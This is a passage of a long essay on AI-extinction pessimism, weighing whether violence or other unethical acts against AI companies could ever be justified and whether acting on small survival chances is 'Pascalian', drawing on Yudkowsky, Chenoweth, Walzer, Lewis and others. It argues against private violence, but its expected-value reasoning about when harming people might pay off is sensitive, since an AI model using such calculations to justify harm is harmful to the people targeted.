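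In 2026 he answered that leaders should ask their followers to behave, and already do, but that this can't always work because some people are mentally ill. He thinks it would be foolish to restrict what everyone else may discuss because of how the least stable listener might react. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

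The AI companies' own leaders have also talked about extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think that calling AI inevitable can make people desperate too.

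One attack, allegedly by a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic, can't show whether forecasts of doom cause violence. The claim that they do also has no bearing on whether the forecasts are true. But if they do push a few people towards violence, a pessimist should weigh that harm when publishing them, and it is a good reason to publish the case against violence alongside them.

### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

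In 2022 Yudkowsky mostly just asserted that no unethical act would save the world. After the attack, he explained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) why private violence in particular wouldn't save it.

He thinks a superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so he sees no protection in stopping it in one city or country. Stopping one person or company is no better, because others would take their place. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips that company would have bought. If a researcher died just before making the next breakthrough, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

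Partial success wouldn't help much either. Campaigners who prevent one coal-fired power station make the world slightly cooler, but Yudkowsky says that if someone shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only a little later. He compares violence to killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which wouldn't help the child, however certain the diagnosis.

A commenter thought this comparison would not persuade the people who most needed it, because an attacker believes the victim is helping to cause the disaster, while nobody believes that puppies cause cancer. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who kills smokers to keep a daughter's cancer from returning.

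Yudkowsky openly says that a treaty would also rest on force, but he argues that people can predict lawful force and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the police won't come for them. He wants Altman to face the same kind of threat as everyone else on Earth, a law against building superintelligence that Altman can learn about and obey. A lone attacker follows no rules that anyone can learn, so nobody knows how to stay safe.

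He uses the same distinction to defend a sentence he wrote for *TIME* in 2023, which said that governments enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The governments would announce this in advance, and the owners could avoid the strike by shutting the data centre down. He also points to the people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They worked for an international system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, which would have solved nothing.

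Several commenters doubted that lawful force and state force are the same thing. One, who lives in Russia, described laws written so that everybody breaks them and no one can avoid punishment by behaving well. Another pointed out that Parliament fought Charles I in the name of norms that the Crown was violating. Yudkowsky had limited his claim to well-functioning states. That is enough to condemn an attack in San Francisco, but a worldwide treaty would also have to work through governments that don't function well.

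Someone else asked what to do if lawmakers refuse to act. Another commenter replied that the United States and China would both protect their AI projects, so private force would have to defeat both countries' armed forces, which is harder than passing a law.

A better objection is that violence could gain time. One commenter argued that closing Google's AI laboratory might gain months in which to pass global legislation or make progress on alignment. The commenter had lawful local efforts in mind, but the same argument applies to violence. Yudkowsky concedes that shutting down part of the research would gain a little time, which pessimists value. He therefore has to argue that violence does more harm than good, rather than that it achieves nothing. His reason is that a treaty needs the support of the public and of governments, and violence drives them away.

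### The record of nonviolent movements

Yudkowsky supports this by saying that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries whose police otherwise function. He doesn't say which statistics. The best-known come from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They classified each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to that result. By their count, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

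Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns are larger. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people are willing to march or strike than to fight. Large crowds are also more likely to include friends and relatives of the soldiers sent to stop them.

Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have succeeded less often in recent years. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time since 2010. Chenoweth's explanations include smaller turnouts and governments that have learned how to respond. Violent campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8% of the time since 2010, so nonviolent campaigns went from succeeding about twice as often as violent ones to about four times as often.

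Critics say violent campaigns may fail more often partly because they face harder opponents, since people may turn to violence where peaceful protest has already failed or the regime is especially brutal. They also point out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that researchers may be reluctant to publish a paper concluding that violence works.

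The data also fit the AI case badly. *You can't trust violence* points out that Chenoweth studied struggles for independence or regime change, not campaigns for a particular policy. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 is a closer match. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by about 2 percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests probably moved white voters 1.5 to 8 points towards the Republicans in 1968 and may have decided that election.

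Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protest and was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't. The commenter was only 40% confident that violence backfires, and had found no good direct evidence on movements that mix the two. Those estimates seem about right for democracies. The research gives a campaign for an AI treaty good reason to stay peaceful, but it doesn't show that violence never works, since violence had a 26% success rate. For AI, that claim depends on Yudkowsky's argument that others would replace any person or company an attacker removed.

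### A one-in-100,000 gain

In the discussion under the 2022 post, a user argued that people should break moral rules even if doing so would raise humanity's chance of survival by only about one in 100,000. The user wrote that dignity exists only in human minds, and that if those disappear, it won't matter how well anyone behaved.

With 8.3 billion people alive, raising humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000 saves 83,000 lives in expectation. Most people would tell a lie to save 83,000 lives, and many would do much worse. Anyone who refuses to act unethically for that gain has to explain why keeping the rule is worth that many expected lives.

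One reply repeated Yudkowsky's warning that an apparent small gain is often a loss. If humanity has a 5% chance of survival and news of the act makes every other effort 1% less likely to succeed, the chance of survival falls by 0.05 percentage points, fifty times the one-in-100,000 gain the user hoped for. The two effects cancel out only if humanity's chance was 0.1% to begin with. Below that, the hoped-for gain exceeds the loss, but a person could rely on this only if they could tell such a small gain from no gain.

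Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do something unethical and have almost everybody die anyway, even if the unethical act worked. He said that people who throw away their ethics imagine they must be getting something in return.

Another user found this too convenient and wrote that warnings about unintended consequences can be an excuse for people who just feel uncomfortable breaking the rules. According to this user, such people look for bad side effects only until the calculation favours the rule.

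Yudkowsky mocks similar reasoning in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He says some of his opponents argue as if AI can't be dangerous because the danger might justify violence, as though the laws of physics ruled out any fact with unwelcome moral implications. But the claim that doing wrong could never save the world is equally suspicious, and in 2022 he gave readers little reason to believe it beyond his own confidence.

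Yudkowsky's later argument answers the objection for attacks on people and companies, because it describes how the AI industry works, which anyone can check. It doesn't cover every unethical act. A successful lie to a government might bring a treaty closer, and nothing about the chip market shows otherwise, so his only argument against lying is still the one from trust.

### What remains if an act would work

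After the attack, an anonymous critic quoted by The AI Daily Brief complained that people who worry about extinction condemned violence mainly because it doesn't work, rather than because they simply don't want it. Others asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. He replied that he hadn't said so, and linked to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*.

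In that essay Yudkowsky argues that evolution has made people unreliable judges of their own reasons for breaking rules. Our ancestors gained from seizing power, and they were most effective at seizing it when they sincerely believed it was for the good of the tribe. Someone who now feels certain that the greater good requires a crime should therefore distrust that feeling. When asked about a case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five, he answers that a human can't be that certain. He grants that a mind without these biases might be right to kill the one person, but he thinks people should keep the rule against it.

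In *Ethical Injunctions*, published the same month, he says that such a rule has to hold even when someone has a good argument for breaking it. The rule exists for times when a person's reasoning has gone wrong, and the argument will still seem good then.

Suppose that breaking a serious moral rule is for the best in one case in a thousand, and that people always recognise those cases but also think they see one in 5% of all the others. Then someone who is convinced that they must break the rule is right only about 2% of the time. They should keep the rule despite their conviction, unless the good they do when right is at least about fifty times the harm they do when wrong. The unilateralist's curse makes this worse when many people are considering the same act.

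The problem remains when the stakes are higher, because a mistake does more harm just as being right does more good. But a person who believes humanity is doomed anyway may think a mistake would do hardly any harm. They would be overlooking the people they hurt and the chance that humanity isn't doomed.

Yudkowsky's answer to an act that seems certain to work depends on human fallibility. Someone who thinks murder is wrong because of what it does to the victim will find that a strange reason not to commit one. One commenter under the 2026 essay, dissatisfied with the whole exchange, noted that long arguments about whether terrorism works make listeners nervous, because a person who needs an argument against terrorism might one day find a better one in favor of it. The commenter suggested keeping ordinary morality in extreme situations because people still need to be able to trust each other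 at the end of the world, perhaps then more than ever, but wasn't confident that this always holds.

### Supreme emergencies

Some philosophers who think certain acts are wrong in themselves still allow exceptions in a catastrophe. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer holds that armies must never deliberately attack civilians except in what he calls a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both close and exceptionally terrible, as a Nazi victory would have been. He thinks Britain may have been justified in bombing German cities while it stood alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. He doesn't think the bombing was justified in the later years of the war, when the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting and when most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died.

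Extinction is terrible enough to qualify, and many pessimists think it is close. But the act must also be able to avert the danger, and there must be no other way to do so. Walzer describes the decision to bomb as a wager, so he doesn't require certainty, but he does require a real chance that the bombing would prevent defeat. Without that chance, it would only have added innocent deaths to a lost war. Even in his own example, that chance was in doubt. A British study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the bombers whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

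Despair therefore makes the exception harder to claim. Someone who thinks everything will fail has to expect the unethical act to fail too, and the more hopeless the situation seems to them, the less they can say that the act would save anyone. To claim the exception, they have to believe that this one act would work even though every lawful plan would fail.

Walzer also meant the exception for political leaders who act for a whole community and bear the guilt afterwards, not for private citizens. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 2004 that this favours states, since a persecuted people without a state can face dangers just as great. Rather than extend the exception to such peoples, he thought it safer to allow no exceptions at all, because so many groups would claim one.

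Threshold deontology is a more general version of the same idea. It holds that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm, unless enough lives are at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a version of it, and Robert Nozick left the possibility open in 1974 when he declined to say whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A standard objection is that any exact threshold looks arbitrary. If the threshold is 10,000 lives, a person may kill an innocent to save 10,000 people but not to save 9,999.

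Extinction would kill far more people than any threshold that defenders of this view are likely to propose, so whether they would allow an unethical act to prevent it depends on how they treat uncertainty. Suppose an act is allowed if the expected number of lives it saves is above 10,000. Since 8.3 billion lives are at stake, an act passes if it has a net chance of more than about one in 830,000 of saving everyone. Almost any desperate scheme will then seem to pass, at least to its inventor, so the prohibition will protect nobody when people are most tempted to ignore it. If an act must instead be likely to save 10,000 people, severe pessimists would have to reject every scheme they think has only a tiny chance of working.

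## Is acting on a chance of a few percent Pascalian?

A person who has ruled out every unethical act still has to decide whether lawful work with a small chance of success is worth devoting a career to. Critics sometimes dismiss such work as "Pascalian", meaning that the choice rests on a huge benefit whose probability is too small, or too poorly grounded, to guide anyone's decision. The word comes from Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging, two arguments that many philosophers think are flawed.

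### The wager

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. A believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and loses only finite pleasures if he doesn't. If p is the probability that God exists, the expected value of believing is p × ∞ plus a finite amount. That is infinite for every p above zero, so no finite benefit of disbelief can outweigh it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, this was almost the first use of decision theory.

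A common objection is that there are rival wagers. Many religions promise eternal bliss to their own followers and eternal punishment to everyone else, and an unknown god might reward honest atheists. Each of these bets has an infinite payoff, so no one can choose among them by comparing expected values.

The infinite reward causes a problem even with one god. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe someone who will believe in God only if a particular ticket wins a lottery with a million tickets. A millionth of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as believing straight away. It may also be impossible to assign a probability to God's existence. Pascal wrote that reason "can decide nothing here", and Hájek has argued that the wager fails for anyone whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities that includes zero.

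### The mugging

Pascal's mugging involves only finite payoffs. Yudkowsky named it in 2007, and Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in a thousand. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to keep so large a promise.

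The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal would have kept his wallet if he had put the mugger's chance of delivering the reward a thousand times lower than one in 10 quadrillion, but nobody can tell two such small chances apart. The mugger can also overcome any doubt by promising a larger reward. Pascal faces rival wagers too. As Hájek and Jackson point out, any stranger in a stadium might secretly have such powers, so by the same reasoning Pascal should give wallets to all of them. Another stranger might reward him just as much for keeping his wallet.

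Yudkowsky had a narrower problem in mind. On one standard way of assigning probabilities, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. But a short description can specify a number so large that the payoff grows far faster than the probability shrinks, and people would then base every decision on the wildest hypotheses. He thinks Bostrom's figures are too small to cause this, and that numbers around 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe, shouldn't cause it either.

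Others think ordinary facts about the future are enough. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. He doesn't need to claim magical powers, because humanity's future could be enormous and buying the drink has a minute but real chance of changing it.

### Three probabilities

People who work on AI risk often reply that the comparison fails because the risk is high. In 2009 Yudkowsky complained that people see a huge payoff and assume the probability must be tiny, a mistake he called the "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy". He was right that large stakes don't make a probability small, but a high risk of disaster doesn't show that anyone can prevent it.

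*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* makes this point with a story. At the end of time, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to rig the toss in everyone's favor in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the stranger almost certainly can't affect the toss, so you would still be giving up your wallet for a minute chance of making a difference.

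For AI, at least three probabilities matter: the chance that a route to survival works, the amount one campaign adds to that chance, and the amount one member of the campaign adds. In this invented example, the route has a 3% chance of working, and without the campaign it would have a 2.7% chance. The campaign has a thousand equally useful members, so each adds a thousandth of the campaign's 0.3 percentage points. The table rounds the number of people now alive to 8 billion and leaves out future generations.

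| | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| The route works | 3% | 240 million |
| The campaign makes the difference | 0.3 percentage points, or 3 in 1,000 | 24 million |
| One member makes the difference | 3 in a million | 24,000 |

A government choosing a policy can use the 3% figure, and a large donor can use the 0.3 points. A person choosing a career adds only 3 in a million to the chance of success, so calling the plan "a 3% chance" overstates that person's own contribution ten-thousandfold.

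Readers of Yudkowsky's blog disagreed in much the same way about a presentation on AI risk. The presentation multiplied an 80% chance that somebody would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill everyone if there were no safeguards, a 40% chance that humanity would put safeguards in place, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason, which gives a little over 7%. Yudkowsky said sane people start internet companies on such odds. A critic replied that a donor would need to be 30% sure of having picked the one organisation without which everyone dies. The critic was asking about one donor's choice, while the 7% was an estimate for a body of work.

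### One-in-a-million risks

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that acting on a chance like 3 in a million is not unusual, since people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks and consider it prudent.

Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners carry a spare engine anyway, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Skipping a single rehearsal would hardly change the risk, but few people think a pilot who does every rehearsal is falling for Pascal's mugging. He also mentions voting in large elections, where one vote has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. Astronomers also search for asteroids, although the chance of a planet-killing impact is between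 one in a million and one in 10 million per century.

Lewis therefore suggests that nobody should call a probability of one in a million or more Pascalian. He considers this threshold very cautious. He thinks one in 10 billion could reasonably count as Pascalian and one in 100 definitely doesn't.

Small risks also add up. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did it once a day for sixty years would have about a 16% chance of being injured at least once. Ignoring the risk at each crossing because it was so small would be a serious mistake. A campaign would make the same mistake if its thousand members each stayed at home because a 3-in-a-million chance seemed negligible.

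The examples have two weaknesses. First, voting takes an hour and a pilot's briefing takes minutes, whereas safety work may take a whole career. One reader of the God's-coin post asked how large a chance has to be to justify a career rather than a small precaution like wearing a seat belt. Second, some people in Lewis's examples, including safety inspectors and asteroid hunters, do devote careers to small risks, but this only shows that society is willing to pay for a few such careers.

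Each emergency rehearsal by a pilot does almost nothing, but across millions of flights the aviation safety system almost certainly prevents crashes. Someone pessimistic about AI, by contrast, joins an effort that will probably fail, and humanity may get only one attempt. Asteroid defence is a closer comparison, because the whole programme will probably never deflect an asteroid that would have ended civilisation, though it costs much less than giving up AI would.

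### Well-grounded chances and outlandish ones

The philosopher Richard Chappell liked Lewis's threshold but thought that even much smaller probabilities could be respectable. In a larger election each vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. If both change in proportion, a vote is worth about as much among 100 million voters as among one million. If good astronomical data showed that a new telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, Chappell would treat that figure like any other probability.

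On his view, a probability is Pascalian if it is tiny and rests on so little evidence that it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He relies on Karnofsky's argument that people should adjust a shaky estimate towards what they would have expected without it. Suppose most projects are worth about 0 units, give or take 1, and a new estimate puts this one at 100, with both errors normally distributed. If the estimate has a typical error of 10, the standard formula for combining it with the prior expectation gives a value of about 1. If the typical error is 100, the value falls to about 0.01. Raising the estimate doesn't help if its uncertainty grows with it.

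Lewis accepted that it matters how well grounded a probability estimate is, but preferred to account for this by adjusting the estimate itself. Someone who finds the arguments about AI outlandish can cut their estimate by a factor of a thousand, but should then act on the reduced estimate.

The 3-in-a-million estimate is much less reliable than a voter's chance of deciding an election. It comes from multiplying three guesses, for the route, the campaign's share and the member's share. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 3 in a billion to 3 in a thousand, or 24 to 24 million expected lives. But most of that doubt is about whether the route can work and whether the campaign helps. Dividing the campaign's effect among its members adds little doubt if they do similar work.

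Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks that whether we may ignore a tiny chance depends on how strange the event would be. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both offers have a tiny chance of success, but he would refuse the mugger and accept the warlord's offer. Snow in Los Angeles is consistent with how we think the world works, whereas the mugger's magic would mean we were wrong about that. Kaczmarek would let people ignore outcomes that are possible only if theories they scarcely believe are true.

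On this test, a treaty that stops AI development is like the snow, because governments have signed treaties before and another one wouldn't overturn anyone's understanding of the world. A sceptic who finds superintelligence itself as outlandish as magic could use the test to justify ignoring the whole subject, but pessimists can't, since they already think superintelligence is likely.

### Yudkowsky's criterion

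Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that we should judge the whole route rather than each contribution to it. In any large project that either succeeds or fails, each extra pound or hour has a tiny chance of being decisive, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He thinks it is fair to call a project Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and its supporters use the size of the payoff to stop people comparing it with other routes.

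Equivalently, we can ask whether humanity could combine enough small chances to have a reasonable chance of success. If each campaigner adds 3 in a million, the equivalent of ten thousand campaigners would supply the whole 3%, but if each adds one in a billion, they would supply only one chance in 100,000.

Yudkowsky also said he doesn't take on long-term projects for a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, though he sometimes avoids doing something because of a danger that small. He thought there should be at least one project with better odds, and that anyone who can't find one should start one or fund someone who will. He rejected all arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts to justify work on extinction risk. He expected people to find medium-sized chances of helping because so many powerful technologies were coming.

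By 2022 he had lost that confidence, and his "death with dignity" post put humanity's chance of survival at roughly 0%. A commenter objected that this was now a Pascal's mugging. The commenter agreed with people who had rejected that comparison because the risk from AI isn't small, but called it "entirely appropriate" if the chance of averting the disaster was as small as the post suggested.

Bensinger replied by quoting Yudkowsky's writing from 2013 and asked the commenter at what chance of survival humanity should stop trying. The commenter suggested around 1 in 1,000 and offered to withdraw the objection if the chance was still above 1%. The commenter's rule for charitable work was to give less weight to outcomes so unlikely that one would expect anything as extreme less than once in human history.

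Bensinger thought even a 1 in 100 chance of survival was obviously far too high to justify giving up, though he stressed that he had invented the figure. He agreed that there is a limit, and said hard work wouldn't be worth doing if it could only multiply an unimaginably small chance by five. The log-odds rule can't locate that limit, because a gain measured in bits doesn't show how large the chance was to begin with.

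Another commenter asked whether voting was a Pascal's mugging too. The commenter who had raised the objection said that it generally isn't, because a voter joins a large group that has a good chance of changing the result. Work on AI safety is similar if somebody will probably succeed, but if success by anyone is extremely unlikely, the whole group is being mugged. This commenter and Yudkowsky applied almost the same criterion and disagreed mainly about the probability to put into it.

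Another reader asked why pessimists didn't switch to dangers that humanity can do more about, such as pandemics. Surviving a pandemic is little help if AI then kills everyone. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving AI and an independent 90% chance of surviving everything else, for an overall chance of 0.09%. Removing all the other dangers would raise this to 0.1%, while doubling the chance of surviving AI would raise it to 0.18%. Switching makes sense if the other danger is likely to come first, if much less effort would remove it, or if the pessimist may be wrong about AI.

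A third reader thought that ordinary human values don't work like this. This reader would never accept a year of torture to raise the chance of a good future by an astronomically small amount, and might have given up alignment research if they had shared Yudkowsky's odds. Bensinger said he would accept the year of torture to create ten planets of thriving civilisations for certain. He admitted that he was less tempted by a tiny chance of a whole universe of them, but attributed this to the difficulty of imagining large numbers. The other reader thought that people don't value distant strangers in proportion to their number, which explains how most people behave at least as well.

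### Wanting to make a difference

A commenter on Lewis's post was uneasy about the size of the commitment as well as the size of the probability. Pascal asked people to spend much of their lives on religion, and the commenter would be reluctant to do that even for a religion with a 1% chance of being true and no rivals. They felt similarly about spending a whole career on a small chance of averting extinction. They wanted to be able to say that their career had probably made things much better, and preferred to give small risks only part of their effort.

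Wanting one's life's work to succeed is reasonable, but it is partly a wish about oneself. Suppose each of the campaign's thousand members could instead save 800 lives for certain, or 800,000 in total. If they all stay, the campaign saves 24 million people in expectation, but has a 99.7% chance of making no difference. A reader of the God's-coin post argued that when many tiny contributions add up to a large change in the risk, it is a mistake to reject each one for being tiny.

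That argument doesn't remove all of the risk, because the group's members succeed or fail together. A thousand campaigners will probably save no one. If each of them saved 800 lives by other means instead, the group would almost certainly do some good. A group that strongly wants to avoid achieving nothing may still choose the certain 800,000 lives, but it should acknowledge that this choice saves over 23 million fewer lives in expectation.

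Efforts to prevent a disaster may also help to cause one, much as praying to one god may offend another. Commenters on the 2022 post gave the example of Elon Musk, whom the AI-risk community helped persuade in 2014 that AI was dangerous. He gave $10 million to safety research the next year, but he also co-founded OpenAI, which many in that community think did more harm than all the community's other work did good. If a campaigner has 3 chances in a million of saving humanity and 2 in a million of dooming it, the expected benefit falls from 24,000 lives to 8,000. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, nobody can tell whether the campaigner's expected effect is good or bad.

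### Risk aversion

Ordinary expected value theory gives a 3% chance of a benefit 3% of the weight of a certain benefit. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that lets cautious people give it less. When there are two possible outcomes, a person takes the value of the worse one and adds the difference between the two values, multiplied by a function of the probability of the better one. For someone fairly cautious, the function might be the square of the probability, so that a 50% chance counts as 25% and a 3% chance as 0.09%.

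The theory's effect depends heavily on what the person is cautious about. If a campaigner applies it to their own contribution, they square 3 in a million, and the 24,000 expected lives shrink to 0.07. If they apply it to humanity's fate, they square the chance of survival with their work (3.0003%) and without it (3%). The difference between the squares is about 1.8 in 10 million, or 1,440 expected lives. The campaigner helps by the same amount in both cases, but in the first they mind much more about having personally achieved nothing.

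Richard Pettigrew has used Buchak's theory to argue that cautious people might have to favour human extinction, because a long future could be terrible as well as wonderful. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. But if a cautious person weights the chance of the better outcome by squaring it, survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, so they prefer extinction. With these payoffs, they want humanity to survive only if the chance of a good future is above about 71%, rather than above 50%.

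The conclusion is so unwelcome that many readers will take it as a reason to reject the theory, or at least not to use it for choices that affect everybody. The conclusion also depends on how likely and how bad the terrible futures are. But it shows that appealing to caution doesn't automatically favour work against extinction.

### Ignoring small chances, and fanaticism

A simpler way to escape the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Bradley Monton has defended such a rule, and the idea dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000. Buffon's threshold would keep the route's 3% and the campaign's 3 in 1,000 but discard the member's 3 in a million. All thousand members would then stay home, and the campaign would disappear even though its own chance was above the threshold.

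People could fix this by applying the threshold to the group, but then they need to say which group, and a mugger could claim to be collecting wallets for a very large one. Petra Kosonen has also shown that discounting small chances can make people vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off.

The opposite view, which philosophers call fanaticism, holds that for any certain good, however large, a chance of some greater good would be better, however tiny that chance is. For example, a fanatic would let a thousand people die for a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving enough others. Most people find this absurd when the chance is small enough, but the view is hard to avoid.

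A 99% chance of saving 2,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. A chance of about 98% of saving 4,000 seems better still. Each further step doubles the number of lives and reduces the chance by 1% of its current value. After 917 steps, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. If each step was an improvement, this last gamble should be better than saving 1,000 lives for certain.

Hájek and Jackson report that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use reasoning of this kind to set out three options. A person can accept the last gamble and be a fanatic. They can stop at some step and refuse to give up a hundredth of their chance of winning, however much greater the prize. Or they can accept every step but reject the conclusion, so that they prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

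Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Some ways of rejecting it make a choice depend on things the choice can't affect, such as how happy people were in ancient Egypt. If extra happiness counts for less when the world has already contained a lot of it, a donor would have to study Egyptian history before deciding whether to take a gamble on the future. The donor might even refuse a gamble while knowing they would accept it whatever historians found. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, examines both arguments. Hájek and Jackson describe his general verdict as "unstable", because some plausible principles support fanaticism and others count against it.

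A pessimist can work on a 3% route without settling this dispute. If at most the 8 billion people now alive can be saved, a chance below 1 in 8 billion can't outweigh saving one life for certain. The chain above would have to stop after 22 doublings, when it reaches 4 billion lives and the chance is still about 80%. Fanaticism arises only when payoffs have no limit, and the unlimited payoffs in this debate come from future generations.

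### How large is the future?

Counting future generations can make almost any chance look worthwhile. If survival led to 10 million billion further lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of securing survival would be worth 10 million lives in expectation. David Thorstad argues that such figures are inflated because they assume humanity will keep surviving if it gets through the present danger.

If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were 1% per century, removing it for this century would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century however high the risk is. In Thorstad's model, people who think extinction is very likely in every century should expect less future to save.

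Pessimists usually reply that superintelligence is a one-time danger and that an aligned one would help protect humanity afterwards. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a 20% risk now would add 200 centuries on average. Nearly all of that value depends on risk falling sharply and staying low for a very long time, and pessimists need separate evidence that it will. The 24,000 lives in the example are those of people already alive, so they don't depend on this assumption.

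### At 3%, 3 in a million and near zero

The table keeps the invented campaign's share at a tenth and lowers the chance that the route works. The middle row uses the chance of survival implied by Yudkowsky's remark to Kevin Roose, and the bottom row is one way to read "0%".

| Chance the route works | Added by the campaign | Added by one member | Expected lives per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | 24,000 |
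| 0.5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Riley Harris's summary of Wilkinson's paper uses £1,500 as the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. At that price, someone who gave £30,000 a year for forty years would save 800 people. The campaigner and the donor break even when the route has a 0.1% chance of success. The campaigner does better at 3% and at 0.5%, and the donor does far better at 0.001%. A pessimist will object that AI would soon kill the people the nets saved. If those people gained ten years instead of sixty, the 800 lives would count as about 133, which is still far more than the 8 that the campaigner would save in expectation at 0.001%.

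For a government or a whole field, a 3% chance of survival isn't Pascalian on any of the tests above. It is 30,000 times Lewis's threshold, 60 times Yudkowsky's and 300 times Buffon's. Risk aversion and doubts about whether the campaign helps or harms can still be reasons not to spend heavily on it. But these are objections to the estimate or the spending, and they would apply to a risky business too.

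The Pascalian charge is harder to dismiss for an individual with 3 chances in a million. That chance passes Lewis's threshold but not Buffon's. Yudkowsky would say that only the whole route's chances matter, and Chappell would ask where the number came from. The strongest objection is that a person may want to have probably achieved something, and no estimate of the route's chances will satisfy that wish. They could put part of their effort into the campaign and the rest into something more likely to succeed, as the commenter on Lewis's post does.

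If the route has a 0.001% chance of working, most of the defences fail. That is fifty times smaller than the 1 in 2,000 chance Yudkowsky refused to act on in 2013, so acting on it is Pascalian by his criterion. One member's chance, one in a billion, is a thousand times smaller than Lewis's threshold. The work saves few people now alive, so the case for it depends on vast numbers of future people and faces both the fanaticism problem and Thorstad's objection. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish 0.001% from 0.0001%.

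Few pessimists can justify an estimate as low as 0.001%, however. Giving Irving's 50% even a 1 in 100 chance of being right raises the overall estimate to at least 0.5%. To stay that low, a pessimist would have to be more than 99.99% sure that Irving and everyone similarly hopeful are wrong. Bensinger said the 0% in Yudkowsky's post wasn't literal. A pessimist who keeps some doubt about their own model will usually end up with a small chance that is still large enough to act on.

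## Applying the rules to a halt, enhancement and work inside the labs

A pessimist who thinks a small chance is worth acting on still has to pick a route. Two pessimists may pick different routes because they follow different rules, or because they follow the same rule but estimate the odds differently. An example with made-up numbers makes it easier to tell these disagreements apart.

### An invented example

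Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be slow and a 90% chance that it will be fast. If nobody does anything more, humanity has a 10% chance of survival in the slow world and a 1% chance in the fast one. A group can put all its effort into one of the three routes.

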